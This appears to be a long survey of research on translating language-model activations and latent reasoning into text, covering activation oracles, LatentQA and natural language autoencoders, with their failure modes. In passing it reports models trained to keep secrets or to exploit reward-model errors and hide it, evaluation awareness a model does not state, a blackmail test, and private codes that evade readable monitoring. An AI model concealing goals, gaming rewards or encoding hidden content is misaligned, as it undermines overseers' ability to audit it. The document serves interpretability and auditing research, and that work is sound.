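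Since the decoder had no question to guess from, it must have taken those values from the vectors. That is good evidence of reading, but other results in the same paper show that the decoder and the model can reach different answers from the same vectors. After a single refinement step, the final model answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, while the decoded equations reached the correct answer for only 36.6%, so on at least a fifth of the questions the model was right and its translation was wrong. After 20 steps, the equations did better than the model, at 62.6% compared with 59.1%.

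Ouali and colleagues say the second gap arises because the decoder can turn a vector close to a valid one into a well-formed solution. They trained it to do this by corrupting its inputs, so that vectors near a valid one would decode to the same text. This makes the decoder more robust, but it also lets the decoder correct a flaw that misled the model itself, so that the translation describes the reasoning the model should have done.

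The result also depends on what replaces the state. The final model's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 47.3% with an average vector, to 39.3% with no vectors, and to 21.6% with vectors from another question. Removing a state takes information away, whereas a state from elsewhere supplies wrong information. The network may also never have been trained on zeros or noise, so a garbled translation of them proves little. A fluent and correct translation of a blank state is much stronger evidence that the translator is guessing the text.

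In 2026, Jakkli and colleagues tested *activation oracles*, which are language models fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. They asked about topics that Chinese models censor. On some prompts, the oracle revealed more with no activations than with the real ones, apparently because the fine-tuning had loosened its own censorship.

A translator could pass a swap test, and even read the latent states perfectly, yet explain nothing about the answer if the reasoning model doesn't need those states. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that Coconut and CODI usually don't need theirs on logic puzzles.

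### Runs that ended in a wrong answer

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate, from 0 to 1, how well each of SELR's translations agreed with the model's final answer. The best variant averaged 0.53 when the answer was right and 0.24 when it was wrong. They take the gap as a sign that the translations contain genuine reasoning, because text made up afterwards would not vary with whether the answer was right.

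An imitator would produce the same gap. A textbook solution agrees with the model's answer when the answer is right and contradicts it when the answer is wrong, as in the last row of the watermelon table. A faithful translation should agree with the answer in both cases. The low figure could also have innocent explanations. The model may have gone wrong after its last latent thought, or a muddled state may have produced a muddled translation. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to check whether the inconsistent translations led to the correct answer, which the rating alone doesn't show.

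With 20 refinement steps, FLaRe's decoder wrote equations that ended in a wrong answer for 37% of the test questions, so it does not always write the textbook solution. It would be stronger evidence that the decoder reads the latent state if its wrong answers matched the model's.

It is harder to know what a good translation of a failed run would contain, because the reference solution can no longer be used as a guide. Dilgren and Wiegreffe reconstruct the steps without a reference solution or a trained translator. For each latent thought, they take the most probable whole number and list the calculations that could have produced it from numbers available earlier. They then test each candidate calculation three times by changing one of its inputs. For example, if the number is 30 and the candidate is 3 puzzles × 10 minutes, changing the 3 to a 4 should change the 30 to a 40.

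On 460 suitable problems, the method found a complete solution for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 when each step had to pass at least one of three checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. For wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 percentage points lower. The model may have skipped steps in those runs, or it may have changed its approach when the numbers changed, which would make the checks fail.

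Their earlier search sometimes found a valid solution in the states behind wrong answers, though in those cases an incorrect solution was more strongly present. A translator trained on reference solutions could therefore report the correct steps for a failed run, pass a check that those steps are in the state, and leave out the stronger reasoning that led to the mistake.

### Inputs where the text and the computation diverge

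One test uses the meaningless filler tokens that help some models answer better. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses the same filler for every question, so the tokens carry no information about the problem. A translator that reads activations at those positions has no useful text next to it to copy. If it described an elaborate written derivation there, that would be a reason to suspect it was guessing. But the extra tokens also change positions and attention patterns, so the improvement may not come from extra computation alone. Nobody knows what the correct translation would be either, so it is harder to confirm that a translator is good with this test than to show that it is bad.

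A sharper test keeps the text the same and changes the state behind it. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They found 54 neutral phrases, like "That means we only need to", that could appear in either situation. The activation oracle gave the same classification for both versions of the problem in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing. This looks like a clear failure, but the test assumes that activations at these neutral phrases still encode whether the problem was complete.

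Their tests on backtracking were slightly more favorable to the oracle. They asked it why the model was about to change course in the middle of a calculation. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after they removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. They also edited some of the reasoning to change why the model backtracked, without changing the tokens under examination. Whenever the oracle correctly changed its explanation, it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

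*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) argues that some of these poor results came from how the oracles were used. The oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, where a model adapts its answer to please the user, an oracle's answers were right only 50% of the time, but comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" produced an AUC of 0.83. AUC is the chance that a true case gets a higher score than a false one, so 0.5 is guessing. The scoring method may not explain all the poor results, since Jakkli and colleagues' best result on sycophancy, 0.60, was already an AUC.

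On a backtracking task, the oracle's explanations averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50. The second score was higher than that of a language model that had read the full text, which recovering the text would not easily explain. Bauer and colleagues also wrote new training questions about what a model goes on to write, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far. Recovering the text helps less with these questions, but the correct answers still come from written reasoning, so the circularity remains.

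Inversion does not fully explain every translator's output. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), models fine-tuned to conceal different words processed identical prompts, and the translations named the secret word at 14–27% of positions.

### Models whose hidden content is known by construction

Researchers can be sure of the right answer by putting the hidden content into the model themselves. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* fine-tuned a target model on biographies of invented people but did not train the translator on them, then asked the translator about each person's country, favourite food and four other attributes.

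LIT named the right country 72% of the time when people's attributes fitted the background their names suggested, but only 3% of the time when the attributes were shuffled among the people. When the attributes were made up, LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on all six. With activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, the translator's answers matched the unshuffled facts better than the shuffled ones, so it was evidently relying on its own associations with the names.

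They also did the reverse, teaching the invented facts to the translator instead of the target. LIT then gave the "correct" attribute 12–45% of the time, although the target had never learned it. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since the expanded dataset had ten or fewer options per attribute. The rest were *confabulation*, specific claims with no basis in the state.

A score of zero could also mean that the activations didn't contain the facts in a readable form, even though the target knew them. This may have been true in the expanded dataset, where a simple probe trained on the activations recovered the attributes of new people only 18–38% of the time.

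The invented biographies test knowledge rather than reasoning. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) made a model whose written reasoning is unreadable but known to the researchers. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on about 85,500 responses with the reasoning converted to ROT-13, a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places. The model then reasoned in cipher and answered in English. It correctly answered 72% of 50 questions about the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died.

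They used the *logit lens*, which requires no trained translator. At each position, they passed a middle-to-late layer's activation through the model's output layer and took the most probable token. These tokens were often the English words behind the cipher, most reliably around layer 58. After removing repeats, they used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to turn the fragments into readable prose, with a prompt that didn't mention the cipher. A larger Llama model then scored the prose against the true text. The scores were clearly better when they kept only tokens above a confidence threshold.

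No step of this method was trained on chain-of-thought labels for these activations, so its success can't come from imitating such labels. It shows that the activations contained readable content. But the cipher is an easy case because, as Fang and Marks point out, light fine-tuning probably left the model's English representations intact. A code that emerged during reinforcement learning might not map onto English so neatly. The model also wrote out its reasoning as tokens, so its activations are not latent states in the sense of Coconut or Huginn.

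A language model can easily add things in the last stage, the paraphrase. For a question about the home state of the first American woman in space, the logit lens yielded "198" and "s", from a remark that Sally Ride flew in the 1980s. The paraphrase gave her year of birth as 1951, which is true but appears nowhere in the model's reasoning. It also wrongly gave her birthplace as Sacramento, the capital of the state in question.

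Another question was about the US secretary of state in 2009. The model's deciphered reasoning named Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama. The paraphrase began with Condoleezza Rice serving under George W. Bush, and switched to Clinton halfway through. Bush was an invention, since the fragments included Obama's name. But the model may have considered Rice without ever writing her name, since the fragment "Cond" appeared several times in the logit lens output and Rice did hold the office until January 2009. Fang and Marks' grader could compare the paraphrase only with the written text, so any mention of Rice counted as an error.

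## Labels drawn from facts the researchers planted or already know

Fang and Marks could check their translations because they had trained the cipher into the model and had the plain text. Researchers can likewise make training labels from facts they already know. They put a fact into a model's input, record the activations, and write a label that states the fact, so they don't have to ask the model how it reasoned. Translators trained this way usually answer questions instead of writing free descriptions, because an activation holds much more than the planted fact and the question specifies which part to report.

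### An instruction in the prompt

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, planted instructions in prompts. One prompt tells a model to imagine it is a pirate and then asks what colour the sky is. The researchers record the model's activations at layer 15, insert them into a copy of the same model, and train the copy to answer "How will the assistant speak?" with "Like a pirate". They use the usual loss, with the answer as the label. The method is called LIT. A control given only the input text could match it on questions about currencies and similar facts.

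Pan and colleagues add an instruction because an ordinary prompt seldom makes a model do anything distinctive enough to label. A translator that receives the instruction's activations could simply copy the instruction's words, so in some examples the researchers withhold those activations and pass on only the ones from the user's message, or from the message and the reply. These later tokens attend to the instruction, so their activations keep some trace of it.

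A language model still writes almost everything else. OpenAI's o1 proposed the instructions, expanded them into conversations, and wrote the questions and answers, producing 16,732 examples. It also wrote the assistant's replies, because the model under study, Llama 3 8B, did not always follow the instructions. The activations therefore come from Llama processing replies that it did not write.

The instruction is therefore the only part of a label known to be true. One instruction is to show "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in the next reply. A training question based on it is how the model will talk about past difficulties, and the label says it will recount them with superiority and ease. o1 generated this prediction from the instruction, and nobody checked whether Llama would behave that way. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a risk of training the translator to hallucinate, and the ICLR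 2026 version of *LatentQA* calls the dataset "pseudo-labeled".

Bauer and colleagues suspect that many of the answers can't easily be read from the activations. If they are right, training teaches the translator to confabulate, because when the activations don't contain the answer, it minimizes its loss by giving the most likely answer to the question.

The translator did learn to extract information from activations, though. Pan and colleagues gave a model a hidden instruction to pretend to be one of 25 scientists, then tried to identify the scientist from a short conversation. Their translator received only the activations from the user's message, while GPT-4 read both the message and the reply, yet the translator was 18.7 percentage points more accurate. In one case the reply mentioned a codebreaker, which would fit Alan Turing or Claude Shannon, and the translator named information theory,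 Shannon's discovery. The translator clearly had information that GPT-4 lacked, but that information was in the hidden instruction, so a translator that recovered the instruction's text would have done equally well.

### A million examples, mostly recovered text

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained their oracles on about a million examples, only a small part of which came from LatentQA. They wanted the oracles to answer questions unlike any in the training data.

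| Training task | Examples | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Write the text just before or after the activations | 600,000 | The text itself |
| Answer a yes-or-no question about a text | 336,000 | Seven existing datasets |
| Answer a question about an instruction | 64,000 | LatentQA, written by o1 |

The text-recovery task is *self-supervised*, meaning that the labels come from the data itself. Researchers take a passage from a web page or a chat log, record activations from part of it, and train the oracle to write the words just before or just after that part. They can make as many examples as they like, and every label is correct. But when the oracle writes the preceding words, the task directly rewards text inversion. When it writes the following words, the label is the original writer's continuation, which may differ from what the model under study was about to write. Bauer and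 colleagues replaced these passages with the model's own reasoning, and the score on their benchmark rose only from 0.244 to 0.274.

Even so, training on text recovery seems to help with other questions. With Qwen3 8B, Karvonen and colleagues compared two training sets of 400,000 examples each. The set with 60% text recovery gave better results on most tests than the set with none, and the full set of one million examples did best. Perhaps the oracle has to learn how a model encodes information before it can answer any questions, and any true text can train it to do that.

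The main tests use facts planted in a model's weights. For a game called Taboo, researchers fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, and the word was not in the prompt. When asked for the secret word, the oracle answered correctly 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a Llama model followed a hidden instruction given in encoded form. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time and the best earlier method 52%, but prompting the model to reveal the instruction worked better than either.

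Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned six models on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with ordinary chat. They gave each fine-tuned model and the original a harmless request for a joke, subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and gave the oracle the difference. An auditing agent that read the oracle's descriptions averaged 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier method. A score of 2 means the agent roughly identified the topic of the bad advice but did not recognize that anything was wrong with it. There may have been little more to find, since only one of the six models gave harmful answers on unrelated topics at a significant rate.

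These results are much better than the near-zero scores that question-answering translators got on shuffled biographies in earlier work. Karvonen and colleagues also rebuilt that test. Their oracles for open models correctly answered about 14% of questions about the invented people, up from about 5% with no training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 correctly answered 35%. The models themselves correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about the people but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, so the activations may not have held the facts in a stable form.

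Recovering the prompt can't explain the Taboo result, because the prompt doesn't contain the secret word, so the result is good evidence that an oracle can read something from the state. But the oracle was wrong about four times in five, and it had not been trained to express doubt.

An oracle usually starts as a copy of the model under study, so it may also inherit that model's secrecy. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an activation can contain a concept that the oracle fails to put into words. The accompanying post reports that an oracle built on a secret-keeping model very rarely recovers that model's hidden word. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by training their oracles on the original model, before anyone taught it to keep a secret. If a model learned to conceal something during its ordinary training, an auditor might have no earlier copy to use.

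### What a planted fact leaves open

In the earlier hint example, training pushed the translator towards reporting the hint only as often as the written reasoning admitted it. Labels based on the planted hint avoid this, because the researchers inserted the hint themselves and can label every activation with "the prompt contains a hint pointing to B", whatever the model wrote.

A label recording that the prompt contained a hint is equally true when the model ignored the hint and worked out the answer. A translator that fits this label perfectly reports a hint for every question that contains one, which doesn't show when the model relied on it. To label reliance, the researchers would have to remove the hint and see whether the answer changes. Those labels would come from an experiment on the model's behaviour rather than from a fact the researchers planted.

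*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that text inversion remains a risk because most planted labels can also be recovered from the input text. Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle only one activation in two thirds of their yes-or-no examples, because inversion could solve many of those tasks when the oracle had activations from the whole passage.

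Anthropic's summary of the work describes a subtler version. A model may encode several details about a user without ever inferring that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess nationalities could make that inference itself and attribute it to the model. Similarly, a latent reasoning state might encode 120 and 30%, and a capable translator could multiply them and report 36 even if the reasoning model never did.

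The other limit is coverage, since researchers can plant a word, a persona or a goal, but not a line of reasoning they haven't thought of. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) regard this as the core weakness of supervised translators. Researchers can train these translators only on activations whose contents they can find out, and the translators have to generalise from those to all others.

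So far, translators have generalised poorly to reasoning that researchers did not plant. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues questioned an oracle 77 times about reasoning in subjects including geometry, physics and logic, and a judge classed 49% of the answers as vague or generic. They also gave the target model arithmetic problems with no written reasoning and asked the oracle to predict the answer. It output 10 and 12 for every problem, including ones whose answers were 138 and −8369.

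The oracle did better with a pirate persona. When the researchers added a weak "pirate" vector to the model's activations, the oracle detected a change before one appeared in the text. But a persona is very similar to the instructions in LatentQA, so this success required much less generalisation than the arithmetic did.

Bauer and colleagues got the largest single improvement in their recipe by going back to labels based on a chain-of-thought. They replaced LatentQA with their own questions about what a model goes on to write, which raised the benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.310. Using activations from more layers and making some smaller changes raised it to 0.435. At present, labels that don't depend on written reasoning cover little of a model's reasoning.

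### Answers that depend on the wording

A translator can also guess its answer from the question. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested an oracle on activations from a model that had already written its recommendation to walk, including activations from the recommendation itself. The test kept the activations fixed and changed only the question.

| Question to the oracle | Correct answers out of 16 |
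|---|---|
| What answer is this model going to give? | 2 |
| What is the model recommending? | 7 |
| Is the model going to say walk or drive? | 11 |

A researcher who used only the first question might have concluded that the activations held no recommendation. The results from the third question look much better, but that question names both options, so someone guessing between them would get about eight right.

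Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found similar problems when they trained question-answering oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 on LatentQA. They started some oracles from autoencoders trained to reconstruct activations and others from models trained on text recovery. Rewording a question raised or lowered scores by about 10 percentage points. In one test, they could ask either why the assistant had answered as it did or whether ethical concern was the reason.

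The oracles also gave invented explanations with great confidence. For a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle's explanation was that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable, which had nothing to do with the request. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find such errors harder to interpret than those in an unprompted description, because the question gives the oracle a cue to build a story around. In another test, oracles that had first trained on two or three million text-recovery examples produced an attempt to reproduce the preceding text instead of an answer to the question. The researchers say their simple recipe, with LatentQA as the only question-answering data, probably made these problems worse. A broader mix of training questions might reduce them.

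Sampling several answers is a partial remedy. In a test with secret words, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on secret words. Agreement among twenty samples worked best for free-text answers. If an auditor could list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one worked better.

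Agreement filters out guesses that vary, but not a bias the oracle repeats every time. If an oracle gives 10 for every arithmetic problem, its answers could agree perfectly. Both studies also tuned or checked their methods on planted words with known right answers. Nobody can yet say what level of agreement to trust for unplanted reasoning.

### Planting a step of latent reasoning

For a latent reasoning model, the useful fact to plant would be a step in the computation. *Cocoracle*, a small hobby project by the developer syvb, came close to this. It trained a Coconut-style version of GPT-2 Large to add numbers, replacing written steps such as "7+5=12 write 2 carry 1" with latent thoughts. It then trained the same model to produce each missing step from the thought that had replaced it. The output exactly matched the label 6.9% of the time.

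The researchers know the task, but they didn't really plant the steps. The labels are the text that the latent thoughts replaced, matched to those thoughts by position, so they train the translator to report a carry whether or not the model carries. The model got only 45% of its sums right when all steps were latent, so many labels may describe a correct step in a run that went wrong.

In iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes*, the same developer describes trying labels that do not depend on written steps. They trained an oracle on a CODI model to predict the final answer, the original question, and the effect of removing a latent step. Researchers can determine all three without knowing how to interpret latent states. But when asked what the model was thinking about, the oracle replied "72", the final answer to the problem. The developer calls the oracle's readings "mostly coherent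 but wrong" and suspects that the training tasks taught it to look for the final answer. They write that good labels for the reasoning itself would require "having already solved" the problem of interpreting it.

Training a reasoning step into a latent state, as SIM-CoT does, avoids that difficulty only if the model then uses the step. *CALR* (2026) examined a system whose latent codes were supervised in this way and then given to a second model, which produced the answers. Accuracy was about 0.53 with the real codes, 0.52 with random codes and 0.51 with none. A translator could therefore have decoded the codes perfectly without explaining how the system reached its answers.

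The best-supported candidate for a label is the intermediate value in Liang and Pan's two-update problems, which is always known. When they stopped the answer position from attending to the latent thoughts and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%. Letting it attend to any one of the first four thoughts restored most of the accuracy. Labeling those thoughts with the intermediate value would therefore describe something the model both holds and uses. *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* offers similar support for the two intermediate values in its CODI model, though that model is small and does only mathematics.

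Neither study trained a translator. A translator trained on their labels could still recover the problem's inputs from the state and calculate the intermediate value itself, rather than reading it there. To prevent this, researchers would need the same question to have different labels depending on what the model did.

One way would be to train two copies of a latent reasoning model to solve the same problems by different routes. For the watermelon problem, one copy would pass through 36, 84 and 63, and the other would go straight from 120 to 84 and then to 21. The researchers would overwrite the 36 with another number and check that the answer changed in the first copy but not in the second. If they gave a translator equal numbers of states from each copy, it couldn't infer the route from the question. Reading the state would give it up to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information about the route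 per problem, as much as in the hint example when the text always admits the hint.

The translator could still learn to recognise each copy from some irrelevant feature of its vectors and write that copy's usual solution. Researchers could test for this with a third copy, trained separately on one of the two routes and kept out of the translator's training. No published translator appears to have been trained on latent steps verified this way.

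## Training on reconstruction of the activation instead of labels

Reconstruction training does not need labels for what activations mean. A second model reconstructs the activation from the translation alone, and the translator's reward depends on how close the reconstruction is to the original. Because the reward does not depend on matching any written reasoning, training would favour mentioning the hint in the earlier example whenever that helped the second model reconstruct the activation.

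The main system of this kind is the *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it from the compressed form, which here is a few short paragraphs of English.

### The verbaliser and the reconstructor

Let h be an activation from one layer of the model under study, usually about two thirds of the way up. The *verbaliser*, which is the translator in this system, starts as a copy of that model. It receives h inside a fixed prompt that asks for a description, and writes four or five short passages, z. The *reconstructor* is another copy, cut off above the layer that h came from. It reads z but never sees h or the original text, and a final linear adjustment turns its last activation into a rebuilt vector, ĥ(z). The loss is the squared distance between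 the two vectors:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖², over many activations h and the texts z that the verbaliser samples for them

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Its output is a vector, so each training step can adjust its weights to bring ĥ(z) closer to h.

The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because its weights affect the loss only through the words it chooses, and the error signal can't pass back through that choice. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with lower reconstruction error more likely. If four descriptions have errors of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, the first becomes more likely and the last less likely.

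Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report progress as the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²), where h̄ is the average activation

A reconstructor that always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The systems score about 0.3 to 0.4 after a first round of supervised training and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end, so reconstructions from the final text still miss 20–40% of the variation in the activations. The score grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes more steps. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Using the system also takes a lot of computation, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads.

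### Claude's guesses in the warm start

The reconstruction loss does not require the text to be readable English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skipped the supervised round, some runs ended in garbled text even though the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose. They therefore keep the supervised round as a warm start, which reintroduces labels.

For the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads a snippet of text that stops at a random point. It is prompted to give the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next, focusing on what that model must be "thinking about". The verbaliser then learns to write Claude's answer from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce that activation from Claude's answer.

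Claude sees the snippet but not the activation, so its answer is still a label, another model's description of the text around the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the prompt "deliberately leads the witness", because they wanted text closer to the verbaliser's eventual task than a literal summary would be. They expect the prompt to introduce unknown biases. They used mostly ordinary documents instead of chats, hoping to make these biases milder, but "did not study this carefully".

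The warm start also continues to exert a pull during reinforcement learning. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe the penalty responsible, which measures how far the verbaliser's next-token probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start. Training subtracts this from the reward, which keeps the text in fluent English. A standard result gives the ideal verbaliser under such a penalty, if the reconstructor stays fixed:

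p(z | h) ∝ p₀(z | h) · exp(r(h, z) / β)

p₀ is the verbaliser after the warm start, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If two descriptions earn the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, so the ratio between their probabilities is unchanged from the warm start.

Suppose the warm start made the verbaliser nine times as likely to describe the activation at the equals sign in 36 + 59 as "carrying the 1" than as "a sum near 92 that ends in 5". If the reconstructor rebuilds the activation equally well from both descriptions, the ideal verbaliser will still write "carrying the 1" nine times as often. Training on reconstruction can correct Claude's guesses only where the correction lowers the reconstruction error.

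### How much of the guess survives

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests this directly by changing what Claude writes. It uses Anthropic's released code and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one run, every warm-start text ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser learned to add the sentence every time, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. In another run, Claude wrote a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of translations still mentioned the city.

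So training removes material that takes up space without helping the reconstructor. The results of a third run were less reassuring. The researchers instructed Claude to make every statement false but related to the snippet, then compared the result with an ordinary run. Another Claude model judged whether each claim was true of the snippet.

| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
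| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two systems rebuild activations almost equally well, but one produces about ten times as many true claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary system's output less truthful than it was after the warm start.

One likely reason is that a few true words provide most of the information needed for reconstruction. Even when told to confabulate, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the snippet correctly. A system warm-started on only the final paragraph of each description, which is about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the topic in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn.

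These were small systems with little training data. Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6 is far more truthful. The text supports 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. But it reconstructs activations less well than the small systems do, with an FVE of only 0.61.

A different warm start also seems to produce a different kind of translation. Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. The warm start used about 50,000 examples of LatentQA questions and nearby-token prediction, none of which described what a model might be thinking. After reinforcement learning, the translations were mostly guesses at the surrounding text. For a problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one translation had Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev expects reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever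 the translator does at the start. The two systems differ in other ways, including the length of the text, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Evidence that the text comes from the activation

Several of Anthropic's cases are hard to explain as imitation of written reasoning, because the translation contained something the model had not written. In one, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The translations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had relied on that earlier answer. The feature-tracing method from the addition study also indicated that the earlier answer had more influence than the tool's result.

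In another case, an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian. The translations referred to Russian well before the reply began, as if the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers therefore searched for training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, and found them.

The largest test concerned *unverbalised evaluation awareness*, in which a model represents that it is being tested but does not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any translation indicated a test. They counted two of 50 ordinary coding sessions as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5% of transcripts as aware, and on seven of those ten the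 model never mentioned a test in its own text.

They then tried to change the model's belief. Adding a vector that represented being tested to the model's activations raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried. Subtracting the vector lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged.

These results are good evidence that the translations respond to something in the state that the written reasoning omits. Šekrst and Geld question whether it is a belief. A state that recorded only that a prompt looked artificial, or had the format of a benchmark, would respond to all three changes in the same way. The measure also missed some clear cases. On a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, Claude wrote about its suspicion that it was being tested more often than the translations revealed it, and even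 translations from tokens next to such a remark did not mention a test.

Editing a translation can also change what the model does. At the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the translations suggested that Claude planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the text to mouse words, rebuilt a vector from each version, and took the difference Δ. They then added it to the original activation:

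h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, where α sets the strength

When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" or "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time. In a second experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the translation made the model choose odd numbers more often. This is the stronger result because the edit didn't mention odd numbers, but the set-up was fragile and the researchers couldn't reproduce the result on the public version of the model. Šekrst and Geld also offer a weaker reading, that the added vector simply works like a prompt saying even numbers are penalised.

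### The audit of a misaligned model

Anthropic also tested whether the translations help an investigator. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 such errors. An auditing agent, also a Claude model, had to find out why the trained model behaved strangely, such as by putting chocolate in recipes. Agents given the translations could find the cause without access to the training data. Agents given a sparse autoencoder, an older tool that splits an activation into separate features, could not do so reliably.

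Some translations named the Oxford study. The autoencoder's training texts did not mention it, but the researchers had started the verbaliser from the misaligned model, which had already been trained on the documents. The verbaliser could therefore have named the study from memory once the activation suggested chocolate. Such a translation would still help an auditor, but it would not show that the activation contained information about the study.

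Two results suggest that memory is not the whole explanation. Autoencoders at a later layer of the same model did not mention reward models, although they mentioned specific biases. The verbalisers that named secret words in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* were trained only on the original models, before copies of those models were fine-tuned to hide a word, so their training could not have revealed the word.

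In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to guess an author's age group, native language or historical period from either a text or translations of the model's own activations on that text. It did better with the translations for almost all 32 phrasings of the question. The text contained at least as much information as the translations, so the translations expressed something that the model could not readily report.

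### False claims and private codes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to read translations for recurring themes and not to trust single claims. False claims about the input text were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training, while the quality of the writing fell steadily. The researchers tried to check claims by deleting each one and measuring how much the reconstructor's error grew. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to settle whether a particular claim was true. Repetition was a somewhat better guide, since claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true.

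These checks all test claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. There is no similar record for checking claims about the model's internal reasoning.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) ran a stricter version of the deletion test on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time, and the reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of them. This figure is a lower bound, because a control test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing a translation had little effect, whereas masking its content words ruined the reconstruction. The reconstruction score therefore seems to depend on the general subject and very little on the particular facts, many of which the activation may not hold.

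A worse possibility is that the two models develop a private code, in which words convey something to the reconstructor other than their English meaning. In a small artificial setting where Dingeto knew the true content exactly, such a code developed in all five standard runs. The reconstructor relied on 53–89% of the coded claims, even though they were false in ordinary English, while a separately trained reconstructor relied on only 8–23%.

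Anthropic found little sign of such codes in its own systems. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) swapped reconstructors between two released systems. For Qwen2.5-7B, an outside reconstructor recovered activations from the translations at least as well as the original one did. For Gemma 3 12B, the original reconstructor did better in one of two tests.

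### Identifying a state without explaining it

Even a translation free of codes could earn a high score without explaining anything. Šekrst and Geld imagine a translation with two claims, that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, removing the second claim, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the rebuilt vector. To find out which account of the model's purpose is right, a researcher would have to alter the state and see what the model does.

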